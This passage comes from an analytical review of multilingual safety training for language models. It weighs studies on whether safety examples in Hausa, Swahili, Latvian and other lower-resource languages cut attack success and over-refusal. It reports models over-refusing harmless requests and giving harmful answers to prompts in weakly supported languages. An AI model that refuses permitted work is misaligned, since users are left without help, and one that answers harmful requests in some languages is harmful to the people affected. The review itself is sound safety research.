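By this count, the chat model gave more harmful answers in the high-resource languages than in the low-resource ones (32 against 21). In the high-resource languages, it also gave more than the base model did, although Meta had trained it for safety. This is because Meta had also trained it to answer questions, whereas the base model rambled in response to two thirds of its prompts, which avoids harmful answers but isn't useful.

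The headline finding that safety training leaves low-resource languages more dangerous therefore does not hold for LLaMA-2 if "dangerous" means the number of harmful answers a user would get. The chat model did refuse far less often in these languages than in high-resource ones, 16 times per 100 prompts compared with 58, but most of the difference consisted of irrelevant replies. GPT-4, however, gave harmful answers more often in the low-resource languages by either measure.

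The counts also raise doubts about how the judge, GPT-4, sorted replies. Shen and colleagues told it to label a reply harmful if the reply "engages with the request on-topic" and harmless if the reply detected the harm and refused. A reply that discussed the topic and discouraged the user, without quite refusing, could count as harmful. This might partly explain why the official chat model's harmful rate was 30 percent even in English, which is high for a model trained to refuse such requests.

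The following rate can't measure comprehension in these models either. The base model's rate was 26 percent in English and 29 percent in both Hausa and Kamba, and LLaMA-2 certainly doesn't understand Kamba better than English. A base model tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it, and some continuations will look relevant whether or not the model understood much. Even after SFT, the following rate in English was only 33 percent. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training data that covered only safety and ethics. That seems right, but it means their main evidence comes from models that couldn't hold a conversation in English.

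### From balanced data to pretraining

Shen and colleagues conclude by elimination that the model must lack something it should have acquired in pretraining. The base model had similar harmful rates in both groups, and the gap opened only once safety training began. The safety data was balanced, which rules out an unequal number of examples as the cause. Training on Kamba alone also failed, so crowding by other languages can't explain the gap either.

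We can learn very little from the similar starting rates, because a model without safety training hardly refuses anything in any language. Its rate of harmful responses will be high whether it understands the language well or badly. A gap that appears only during safety training also fits the rival explanation, that the model understands the requests but the training doesn't work in some languages.

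Shen and colleagues trained their own models on balanced data, so a larger number of examples can't explain why high-resource languages improved more in those models. (It may well explain the official chat model's gap, because Meta didn't disclose the languages in its safety data.) But the same number of examples can still teach a model more in some languages than in others. Spanish, Portuguese and French are closely related and share much of their vocabulary, so an example in one could help with the others. Hausa, Kamba and Mongolian have no such close relatives in the mixture.

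Several other causes have not been ruled out, and bad translation is the most obvious. Translation is least reliable in the same languages that LLaMA-2 knows least, so the experiment cannot show whether the model failed to understand good Igbo examples or failed to learn from bad ones. Data quality can matter a great deal even in a language with much more text. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a project that trained models on translated Hindi preference data, where 40,000 examples that passed a quality filter worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. That project covered general alignment, not only safety. In *MPO*, which proposes a new multilingual safety training method, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that both RLHF and DPO work poorly with noisy data in many languages.

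The training may also have used too few examples. Shen and colleagues don't state how many they used, and they didn't repeat the training with more. A model that starts with a weak grasp of Igbo might need five times as many Igbo examples as Spanish ones to reach the same refusal rate. In that case, weak comprehension would be part of the cause, but more safety data would still fix the problem, and the conclusion about pretraining would not follow. Training on increasing amounts of data would show whether the improvement levels off early in Igbo or just comes more slowly.

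The base model was weak. *The Language Barrier* tested one model of seven billion parameters, and a stronger model may learn more from the same examples. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a study of safety in ten languages, found that LLaMA-2-Chat was less safe in English than Vicuna, a chat model built on the original LLaMA, but safer in the other languages. The paper attributes this to the stronger base model, although the two chat models also differed in their later training. This is in a sense a pretraining explanation, but the remedy is different. If a larger or better model understands more Hausa from the same amount of Hausa text, nobody has to collect more of it.

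Finally, the training method may have been unsuitable. SFT on the mixture left the harmful rate at 62 percent in French, and reinforcement learning raised it back up to 69. A method that does so badly in French is a weak basis for conclusions about Igbo. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compared SFT with DPO for multilingual safety and found that DPO balanced safety and general usefulness better, with 54.7 percent fewer harmful outputs. This shows that the choice of method can matter a lot, though it isn't evidence about a language like Kamba.

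Shen and colleagues ruled out one technical explanation, their use of LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. When they repeated the SFT run with all the parameters adjustable, the harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 70.0 percent instead of 70.6. They also ran one direct test of pretraining by repeating the SFT on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with further multilingual pretraining, and found a difference of about two points.

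### Whether the examples helped less or not at all

In their introduction, Shen and colleagues write that training on low-resource languages brought "little to no improvement". The difference between little and none matters for deciding where to spend money. If safety examples don't help at all in a language the model barely understands, collecting them is a waste until someone improves the model's pretraining. If they help half as much as in a language it knows well, it may still be worth collecting twice as many.

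Some of the results suggest that the added safety data didn't help. Training on Kamba alone had no benefit, and the gain after reinforcement learning could have been due to chance. After SFT on the mixture, the number of harmful answers in the low-resource languages stayed at about 20 per 100 prompts. On average, the extra refusals it produced replaced irrelevant replies rather than harmful ones.

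There is more evidence, however, for a smaller benefit. SFT on the mixture lowered the harmful rate in all five low-resource languages, though by only a point in Kamba, and raised refusals from about 5 to 8 per 100 prompts. In Hausa, where it worked best, refusals rose from about 3 to 10, and harmful answers fell from about 26 to 22. These gains came from machine-translated examples and a method that performed poorly even in French, so they are more likely a lower limit than an upper one.

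Meta's chat model is better evidence of what a model with this pretraining can learn. Its harmful rate in Kamba was 44 percent, compared with 74 percent for the base model. Per 100 Kamba prompts, refusals rose from about 8 to 20 and harmful answers fell from about 21 to 16, with no reported additional pretraining in Kamba. It is unclear whether the model had learned to recognise harmful requests in Kamba, because Shen and colleagues tested only harmful prompts in these languages. It may have been refusing harmless Kamba requests just as often.

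## Training on safety data in the low-resource language itself

The second premise, that safety examples in a low-resource language change little, rests on experiments with LLaMA-2, a model from 2023. In October 2026, three groups published results from training newer models on such examples. One used Hausa alone, another 44 languages at once, and the third ten African languages. All three changed their models' behaviour a good deal. It is harder to tell how much safer the models became, because some measures of safety also improve when a model writes nonsense.

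### Ten thousand examples in Hausa

After reviewing the field in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) experimented on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset that gives two answers to each prompt and labels how safe the answers are.

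Human editors then corrected 3,000 of the examples. They fixed the grammar, adjusted the formality and replaced Western organisations with local ones. They also restored harmful meaning that the translation had softened. They did not correct the other 7,000 examples, so some probably taught the model to refuse requests that the translation program had made fairly mild.

The researchers ran SFT on the 3,000 corrected examples and, separately, on all 10,000. They then applied DPO to each resulting model, which gave them five versions to compare, including the original.

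Google's Gemini judged the replies to 500 harmful Hausa prompts and 200 harmless ones written by native speakers. For helpfulness, helpful answers earned one point and partly helpful answers earned half a point. For language quality, high-quality answers earned one point and medium-quality answers earned half a point.

| Version | Refusal rate on harmful prompts (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (%) | Language quality, harmful prompts (%) | Language quality, harmless prompts (%) |
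|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| SFT on 3,000 | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 20.3 |
| SFT on 3,000, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| SFT on 10,000 | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 26.8 |
| SFT on 10,000, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 | 13.3 |

Lemofouet and colleagues mark the last column as provisional for the four trained versions.

The original model has a refusal rate of 100 percent, but Gemini rated 96.2 percent of its "refusals" as low quality and only 0.4 percent as high. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model described the shop in muddled Hausa. The researchers conclude that it seems safe only because its Hausa is so weak. The refusal rate stayed at 100 percent after training, so it can't show whether the training made the model safer.

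SFT taught the model to write refusals. Before SFT, Gemini rated about 4 percent of the model's replies to harmful prompts as medium or high quality. This rose to 32 percent after training on 3,000 examples and 45 percent after 10,000. When asked about the candles, the model trained on 3,000 examples told the user not to steal them and warned of legal consequences.

The same version also refused 40.5 percent of the harmless prompts, about four times as many as the original. The paper describes no separate set of ordinary requests in the training data, so the model had few examples of when not to refuse. Subtracting the 40.5 percent from the 32 percent wouldn't measure how selectively the model refused, because Gemini was answering a different question for each figure. But these figures don't show that the model refused harmful requests more readily than harmless ones.

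Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples cut over-refusal to 24.5 percent and improved helpfulness and language quality. So unedited machine translations into Hausa can be useful, and the benefit of more data hadn't levelled off at 3,000 examples. However, the experiment doesn't show whether quality or quantity matters more, because no version was trained on the uncorrected examples alone or on 10,000 corrected ones. The extra examples also paired two safe answers instead of a safe one with an unsafe one. Some of the preferred answers may have offered real help, which could explain part of the fall in over-refusal.

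The training probably did not improve the model's comprehension of Hausa. When asked in a harmless prompt what dahu is (a food made from millet), the original model replied in Chinese. After SFT on all 10,000 examples, the model said in fluent Hausa that dahu is an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated this answer helpful and of high quality. The helpfulness score evidently rewards fluency even when the content is wrong.

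Lemofouet and colleagues read the DPO results as a trade-off in which the model learns when to refuse but becomes less fluent. A simpler reading is that DPO undid the SFT. Both DPO versions score within four points of the original model on every measure, and several of their printed replies nearly repeat the original's, including the answer in Chinese.

The low over-refusal figures are also suspect. Even a partial answer earns half a point, so if the original model refused 9.6 percent of the harmless prompts and at least partly answered the rest, its helpfulness score would be 45 percent or more. The reported score is 25.6 percent. All five rows have the same mismatch, so the over-refusal column must leave out many replies that failed to help.

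### Why the same model can score 100 or 28.8 percent

A separate test of Qwen2.5-7B in six other low-resource languages found that it refused only 28.8 percent of harmful prompts. The two studies used different languages and prompts, but the most likely reason for the large gap is that they count unintelligible replies differently.

In the Hausa study, Gemini labeled each reply safe or unsafe, and every safe reply counted as a refusal. A garbled reply would normally count as safe because it gives no usable help with a harmful request. A method that counts only actual refusals would score the same reply as a failure to refuse. Suppose a model gives 29 refusals, 66 garbled replies and five harmful answers to 100 harmful prompts. Its refusal rate is 95 percent by the first method and 29 percent by the second.

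This explanation is an inference, and confirming it would require scoring the same set of replies both ways. But examples in the Hausa study support it. Lemofouet and colleagues report a 100 percent refusal rate for the original model, yet they print replies from it and comment that these contain no refusal.

### Forty-four languages at once

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They started from 2,500 harmful English prompts, replaced the words that made each one harmful with gaps, and had a language model translate the rest. The model then filled the gaps in the target language, sometimes with harmful words and sometimes with harmless ones. Harmful prompts therefore have harmless counterparts with almost the same wording. This makes the test demanding, because a model that refuses everything in Yoruba, or everything phrased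 suspiciously, will also refuse the harmless prompts.

They used 2,000 of the original prompts for training, in 44 languages including English. Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba were the only ones from sub-Saharan Africa. For testing, they used a separate set of 200 harmful requests, expanded in the same way into 60 languages. Sixteen of these languages were held out, meaning they appeared in the test but not in the safety data.

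The SFT mixture for Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, contained about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 answers to harmless prompts from the safety data, and 1.85 million general examples meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI trained on a 400,000-example sample of the same mixture. That is fewer than a thousand refusals per language on average, far fewer than the Hausa study used for its one language.

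For DPO, each model wrote several answers to the same prompt, and a judge model labelled them to form pairs. After SFT, Apertus gave so few harmful answers that 53,184 of its 58,272 pairs concerned harmless prompts, so DPO mostly trained it to stop refusing harmless prompts. In the Hausa study, the pairs came from a translated dataset rather than the model's own answers, which may be one reason DPO worked so differently there.

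The table shows averages over all 60 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as a share of usable replies, not of all prompts, after discarding replies such as endless repetition or copies of the prompt. The last two columns show results on English tests of general ability, one with exam questions in many subjects and the other with school maths problems.

| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Exam questions (%) | School maths (%) |
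|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Official chat version | 10.3 | 10.3 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| | + SFT | 3.0 | 13.4 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| | + SFT and DPO | 1.4 | 6.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Official chat version | 2.3 | 23.2 | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| | + SFT | 3.0 | 13.5 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| | + SFT and DPO | 1.3 | 6.0 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Official chat version | 21.5 | 2.7 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| | + SFT | 4.3 | 28.4 | 60.6 | 75.6 |
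| | + SFT and DPO | 2.9 | 19.8 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Official chat version | 15.9 | 4.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| | + SFT | 1.7 | 14.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 |
| | + SFT and DPO | 2.0 | 5.3 | 63.6 | 68.5 |

SFT sharply reduced attack success in every model except Apertus-v1.5, which had little room to improve, but it also made the other three refuse more harmless prompts. DPO reversed all or nearly all of that increase in Apertus and Llama. It also lowered over-refusal in Olmo, which still refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts.

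That figure may be somewhat too high. Neuwinger and colleagues asked fluent speakers to check a sample of prompts. The speakers agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals of supposedly harmless prompts may be reasonable. The check covered 11 languages, all European except Chinese. No human checked the Amharic, Swahili or Yoruba examples in this way.

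Llama's general ability fell substantially, by about 8 points on the exam questions and 15 on the maths problems. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general examples in the mixture caused the drop, and some of their other results support this. When they trained base models on the safety data alone, the maths score rose from 75 to 81 percent in Olmo and stayed at 56 percent in Llama. But it fell from 50 to 45 percent in Apertus, so the safety data may also do some harm.

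Llama's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese also fell, from 4.3 to 1.7 percent, on the harmful prompts from Deng and colleagues' 2023 study. The improvement therefore isn't limited to prompts built the same way as the training data.

These results are far better than the ones Shen and colleagues got from LLaMA-2. Their choice to start with a base model doesn't explain the difference, because the base version of Apertus-8B that Neuwinger and colleagues trained ended with an attack success rate of 1.5 percent, almost the same as the chat version. Neuwinger and colleagues had both better safety data and models with newer pretraining, and their experiment doesn't measure how much each contributed.

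### Languages left out of the safety data

On average, attack success fell to similarly low levels in the trained and held-out languages. If own-language examples were essential, the held-out languages should have improved much less. In Llama, attack success fell from 16.0 to 2.0 percent in the trained languages and from 16.0 to 2.1 percent in the held-out ones. In Apertus-8B, the corresponding drops were from 10.2 to 1.1 percent and from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. In Olmo, they were from 24.3 to 2.8 percent and from 15.1 to 3.3 percent.

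However, many of the held-out languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. Hausa and Zulu have only distant relatives there. In Apertus-8B, Hausa finished at 6.9 percent and Zulu at 9.7, while the other 14 held-out languages finished between 0.8 and 2.1 percent. Without Hausa and Zulu, the held-out average would be 1.4 percent instead of 2.3, close to the 1.1 percent for trained languages.

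The following table compares Hausa and Zulu with the three sub-Saharan languages in the training data. Each cell gives the percentage for the official chat version and then for the model after SFT and DPO.

| Language | Attack success, Apertus-8B | Attack success, Olmo | Attack success, Llama | Over-refusal, Apertus-8B | Over-refusal, Olmo | Over-refusal, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic (trained) | 31.8 → 1.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 0.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 4.5 |
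| Swahili (trained) | 13.9 → 1.4 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 7.1 → 10.5 | 0.3 → 45.1 | 5.8 → 5.6 |
| Yoruba (trained) | 26.7 → 1.2 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 0.0 → 27.3 | 0.6 → 9.7 | 0.0 → 14.7 |
| Hausa (held out) | 11.1 → 6.9 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 3.8 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 13.7 | 10.4 → 7.7 |
| Zulu (held out) | 12.4 → 9.7 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 10.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

In Apertus-8B, the three languages in the safety data finished between 1.2 and 1.4 percent, far below Hausa and Zulu. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that safety data in a language can help there in a way that data in other languages can't. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because Apertus's pretraining data may have contained more Swahili than Zulu. Training the model twice, once with Hausa safety examples and once without, would be a much better test. The pattern is also weaker in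 the other two models. Llama finished at 3.6 percent in both Amharic, which was in its safety data, and Hausa, which wasn't.

Some of the gains came with many more refusals of harmless prompts. The attack success rate against Olmo in Swahili fell to 1.0 percent, but the model also began refusing 45 percent of harmless Swahili prompts, up from almost none. Its refusal selectivity is at most 54 points, because it refused at most 99 percent of the harmful prompts. Apertus-8B went from refusing no harmless prompts in Yoruba to refusing 27 percent of them. Both models seem to have partly learned to refuse prompts of a certain kind in the language, whether or not they are harmful.

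Llama in Swahili is the cleanest success. Its attack success fell from 16.8 to 2.6 percent, while its over-refusal hardly changed.

### What happened in Amharic

Attack success in Amharic fell from 31.8 to 1.3 percent in Apertus-8B after training on safety data, but rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent in Olmo after training on the same kind of data. Neuwinger and colleagues don't mention the rise when they discuss their training results.

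It could mean that Olmo had become able to answer. At first it may have written too little coherent Amharic to say anything harmful, and the thousands of helpful answers in the training data may have taught it to write the language before it learned when to refuse. Its over-refusal rate of 0.0 percent after training would be consistent with this.

But if that explanation were right, more replies should be usable after training, and there are signs that fewer were. Neuwinger and colleagues flag any average that includes a language with fewer than 30 usable replies. Olmo's average attack success is flagged after DPO but not before. The full test has about 2,900 translated prompts per language, so after DPO nearly all of Olmo's replies in at least one language must have been unusable.

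They don't say which language it was, but a rate based on fewer than 30 replies can take only certain values. Of Olmo's 59 non-English rates after training, only those for Amharic, Armenian, Basque and Bengali match one of these values. Amharic's 23.1 percent, for example, could be 3 harmful answers out of 13, or 6 out of 26.

If Amharic is the flagged language, the rise is almost no evidence of how likely Olmo is to give harmful answers in it, because with 3 out of 13 the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 54 percent. The training would then mainly have destroyed Olmo's ability to reply in Amharic. This is an inference from a footnote and some rounding, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that Olmo gained a new ability.

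Judge error could add to the uncertainty, since one wrong label among 13 replies would move the rate by almost 8 points. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other judge models rescore 5,000 replies from Apertus-8B and Llama. In low-resource languages, their agreement with the main judge on harmful answers was only 0.31 and 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, both judges' scores also showed that attack success fell overall between the official chat versions and the final models. Judge error could therefore distort the result for one language, but it's unlikely to have produced the general improvement.

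The fall in Apertus-8B's rate of harmful answers is also probably smaller than it looks. In an earlier run, Neuwinger and colleagues scored every reply, including unusable ones, and found harmful answers to only 4.9 percent of the Amharic prompts. If the model gave about as many harmful answers in the later run, its starting rate of 31.8 percent among usable replies implies that only about 15 percent of its replies were usable. As a share of all prompts, harmful answers would then have fallen from about 5 percent to at most 1.3 percent. That is a real improvement, but the model initially failed to produce usable Amharic for most prompts.

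The starting rate in Yoruba has the same problem. It was 26.7 percent of usable replies in the later run and 9.6 percent of all replies in the earlier one.

### Ten African languages together

*AfriGuard* covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. It tests existing models and also trains two small ones: Tiny Aya Earth, a multilingual model, and AfriqueQwen3.5-4B, a version of Qwen that other researchers had adapted to African languages.

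A language model wrote the examples in English, based on situations from the countries concerned. Native speakers checked the labels and corrected the machine translations. Each situation led to two harmful and two harmless prompts, so the training data, unlike the Hausa set, had many requests that a model should answer. Each language had between 948 and 980 training prompts, and the researchers also used a larger synthetic set without the same human checks.

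Two kinds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were tested. Plain SFT trained the models only to give a suitable answer or refusal, while structured SFT also trained them to state whether the prompt was harmful and what type of harm it involved.

In one test, the models sorted prompts into safe and unsafe. They were scored by F1, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms, and guessing would score about 50 out of 100 on such balanced data. In the African languages, Tiny Aya Earth improved from 75.5 to 86.8 with plain training and to 86.4 with structured training. The plain examples never labelled any prompt as harmful, so the model must have improved just by learning which requests to refuse and which to answer.

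AfriqueQwen gained most in English, where plain training raised its score from 41.8 to 82.0. The training probably fixed the model's trouble following the test's instructions, since a Qwen model is unlikely to have understood English that badly. Some of Tiny Aya's improvement could have the same cause.

Before training, the models often failed to help with harmful prompts only because their replies were garbled or incomplete, which *AfriGuard* calls "incidental non-assistance". After plain training, both models gave more proper refusals and their language improved. Structured training had the same effect on Tiny Aya but made AfriqueQwen's replies worse, even in English.

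This agrees with the Hausa result that SFT can turn accidental safety into deliberate refusals. But the models were trained on all ten languages together, and most comparisons use average scores, so the results don't show how much the examples in any one language contributed.

### Whether the models barely understood these languages

None of the three groups measured how well its models understood the languages before training, but other results give some idea.

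Llama-3.1-8B, whose Swahili results were the clearest success, understood most of the harmful Swahili requests in Nawal and colleagues' summarising test. But it writes African languages very badly, scoring 8.4 out of 100 for language quality across the ten African languages in *AfriGuard*, compared with 74.1 in English. In Swahili, then, Llama resembles the imagined model that understands a language but cannot write it, so its success there isn't evidence against the comprehension explanation.

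Tiny Aya Earth could already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well before training, so it must have understood many of them. The Apertus-8B results in Yoruba are harder to interpret because the model's comprehension of Yoruba is unknown. The training clearly had an effect, but the jump in over-refusal suggests that the model often couldn't distinguish harmful prompts from their harmless counterparts.

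Qwen2.5-7B in Hausa is probably the closest case to a model that barely understands the language. Training on the safety data taught it to write fluent refusals, but also made it refuse many more harmless requests. One would expect this if examples can teach a model how to word a refusal but not what the prompts mean.

The second premise is therefore wrong as a general claim about low-resource languages. Safety data in Swahili can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and it causes little over-refusal if the model understands the language. The premise could still be true of languages a model barely understands. Small open models did worst in Igbo and Lao in the summarising test, and neither is among the 60 languages that Neuwinger and colleagues tested.

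## Whether safety data in better-understood languages helps more

For a model that barely understands Igbo, English safety examples might help more than Igbo ones, because it can learn from the English ones which requests are harmful. But that learning only protects Igbo speakers if the model connects an Igbo request with its English equivalent, and a model with weak comprehension does that badly.

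A fair comparison of the two options needs the same number of examples in each language. Krasnodębska and colleagues came closest to running one with RefusEU, their dataset in 12 European languages.

### Four mixtures of European languages

A language model wrote the RefusEU prompts directly in each language, which avoids some of the translation errors that complicate the LLaMA-2 experiments. Each language has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts, all of them harmful.

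Krasnodębska and colleagues started from versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters that other developers had modified to remove refusals. These models answered more than half of the harmful prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement. But Meta had originally trained both models to refuse, so the new training may partly restore that behavior rather than teach it from scratch.

The researchers then ran DPO on four mixtures of languages. The table shows average attack success rates. The higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

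| Training data | Examples | 8B, higher-resource (%) | 8B, lower-resource (%) | 70B, higher-resource (%) | 70B, lower-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
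| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Meta's official chat version | not disclosed | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

In the 70B model, the balanced mixture protected the lower-resource languages best and English alone protected them worst. In the 8B model, the balanced mixture was the worst of the four, and English alone did better with a twelfth of the examples.

According to the paper's abstract, training only in English is not enough for safety in other languages. That fits the results for the 70B model, which ended up less safe in the lower-resource languages than Meta's own version, but it fits the 8B results poorly. Both the paper and the project page of NASK, the Polish research institute behind the dataset, say that the balanced mixture consistently gives the lowest average across all languages. But in the 8B model that mixture has the highest average of the four,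 3.52 percent, compared with 2.52 for English alone and 2.13 for the mixture without English.

The mixtures also differ in size, so the 70B model may have gained from more examples rather than more languages. The mixtures with and without English are nearly equal in size, but comparing them does little to separate these explanations. Leaving out English raised the 70B model's lower-resource average from 0.77 to 2.86 percent, mostly because Polish rose from 0.55 to 8.25 percent, even though both mixtures contained the same Polish examples. Leaving out English lowered the 8B model's average. Krasnodębska and colleagues report only one run per mixture, so some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

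### One language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately. This gives 12 runs of equal size, including the English-only run. The next table shows attack success in the six lower-resource languages. The last column averages the nine runs on languages other than English, French and the tested language.

| Tested language | Before training (%) | Own-language data (%) | English data (%) | French data (%) | Data in another language, average (%) |
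|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 79.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Czech | 58.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Slovak | 62.1 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 11.7 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| Latvian | 53.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 20.1 |

English data worked better than data in the language itself for Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian, but not for Czech or Slovenian. The differences are at most two points, close to what chance could produce with 1,400 prompts. It's safer to conclude that the two worked about equally well, and that both worked far better than data in most other languages.

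Training on Latvian or Lithuanian protected other languages least. Attack success across the other 11 languages averaged 22 percent after Latvian training and 16 percent after Lithuanian training, compared with under 3 percent after English training. Latvian examples cut the Latvian rate from 54 to 8 percent but left the English rate at 35 percent, so what the model learned from them applied mostly to Latvian.

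Poor examples don't seem to explain why Latvian transferred less well. A reviewer used machine translations to check 100 pairs per language and found that only 63 of the rejected Latvian answers were dangerous, which weakens the contrast that DPO learns from. But the count was also 63 in French and only 57 in German, and both transferred well.

Safety data in a closely related language helped only in some cases. Spanish and Portuguese training each brought the other language down to about 2 percent. Latvian training left Lithuanian at 18 percent, worse than Polish or German training did, although Latvian is Lithuanian's only close relative in the set. Using a related language seems to work only if the model handles that language well.

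Handling the language of the safety data well isn't enough, though. The 8B model scored almost the same on exam questions in French and Portuguese (55.5 and 55.6 percent), yet French safety training brought Latvian down to 7 percent and Portuguese training left it at 26 percent.

### Answering in a different language

The language of the replies may explain much of this. After French training, the 8B model answered only 23 percent of the Latvian prompts in Latvian, compared with 72 percent after Portuguese training. Krasnodębska and colleagues don't state which language it used instead, but English is the most likely. If so, French training protected Latvian speakers partly by making the model reply in English, a language in which it refuses readily.

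The Polish results fit this too. The model was about as safe in Polish as in English after both Latvian and German training. After Latvian training, it answered Polish prompts in Polish only 19 percent of the time, and attacks succeeded 33 percent of the time in Polish and 35 percent in English. After German training, it answered in Polish only 7 percent of the time, and attacks succeeded 3 percent of the time in Polish and 4 percent in English.

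English-only training also made the 8B model reply in the wrong language more often. Before training, it answered 84 percent of the lower-resource prompts in the right language, and afterwards it did so for just under half. The 70B model almost always replied in the prompt's language, so its results are a better test of whether refusals carry over into that language. English-only data did worst in that model, but this isn't decisive because the English-only mixture was also the smallest.

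A refusal in English still withholds the harmful help, but users with harmless requests get worse answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models short writing tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 2.05 before safety training, 1.71 after training on all 12 languages and 1.14 after training on English alone. These scores call for some caution because, in another run, the paper prints the same six higher-resource numbers for fluency and correctness.

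The training data also contains no harmless prompts, and the researchers didn't measure over-refusal, so blanket refusal may account for some of the low attack success rates.

### Why Latvian can't stand in for Kamba

The models understand even the weakest languages in RefusEU fairly well. On the same exam questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, the 8B model scored 64 percent in English, 49 in Polish and 41 in Lithuanian. After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, its Lithuanian score is about two fifths of its English one. The 70B model scored 61 percent in Lithuanian. The exam questions weren't available in Latvian, but the 8B model gave harmful answers to 54 percent of the Latvian prompts before training, which it could hardly have done without understanding many of them.

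Twi is a very different case, because the models that Oppong and colleagues tested copied Twi prompts or drifted into other languages. Such a model may be unable to connect a Twi request with anything it learned from English refusals, and equally unable to learn from Twi refusals. The RefusEU method wouldn't currently work for Twi or Kamba, because it needs a language model that can write thousands of convincing prompts and refusals in the language.

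Polish and Latvian results therefore show how safety data works when comprehension is moderate or good.

### Training the model to treat translations alike

If weak connections between languages are the obstacle, training could strengthen them directly. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on English answers while also training the model to represent a prompt and its translations in the same way. Their method needs translated prompts but no answers in the other languages.

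A model turns a prompt into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Bu and colleagues take the final layer's vector for the prompt's last token, apply a simple learned transformation, and scale the result to length 1. They do this for the same prompt in all ten of their languages and put the resulting vectors side by side in a matrix. They calculate the matrix's singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₀, which measure how strongly the vectors lie along each of ten perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. If all ten vectors lie along a single line, σ₁ is large and the others are zero.

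The added training objective, which they call the consistency loss, rewards this:

Consistency loss = −log [exp(σ₁ ÷ τ) ÷ (exp(σ₁ ÷ τ) + … + exp(σ₁₀ ÷ τ))]

Total loss = English DPO loss + λ × consistency loss

Here τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the singular values, and λ sets how much consistency counts relative to the English training. With only two languages, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, assuming it isn't negative. If τ is 0.2, unrelated vectors (c = 0) give a loss of 0.69, partly aligned ones (c = 0.5) give 0.07, and identical ones give less than 0.001. Training therefore pulls the Swahili and English vectors together, so the model should respond to the Swahili prompt as it does to the English one.

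The researchers used 2,835 English prompts with answer pairs and had GPT-4o translate the prompts into nine languages. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 180 further prompts and measured the share of replies that a judge model rated safe.

| Language | Untrained (%) | English DPO (%) | English DPO with consistency loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
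| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |

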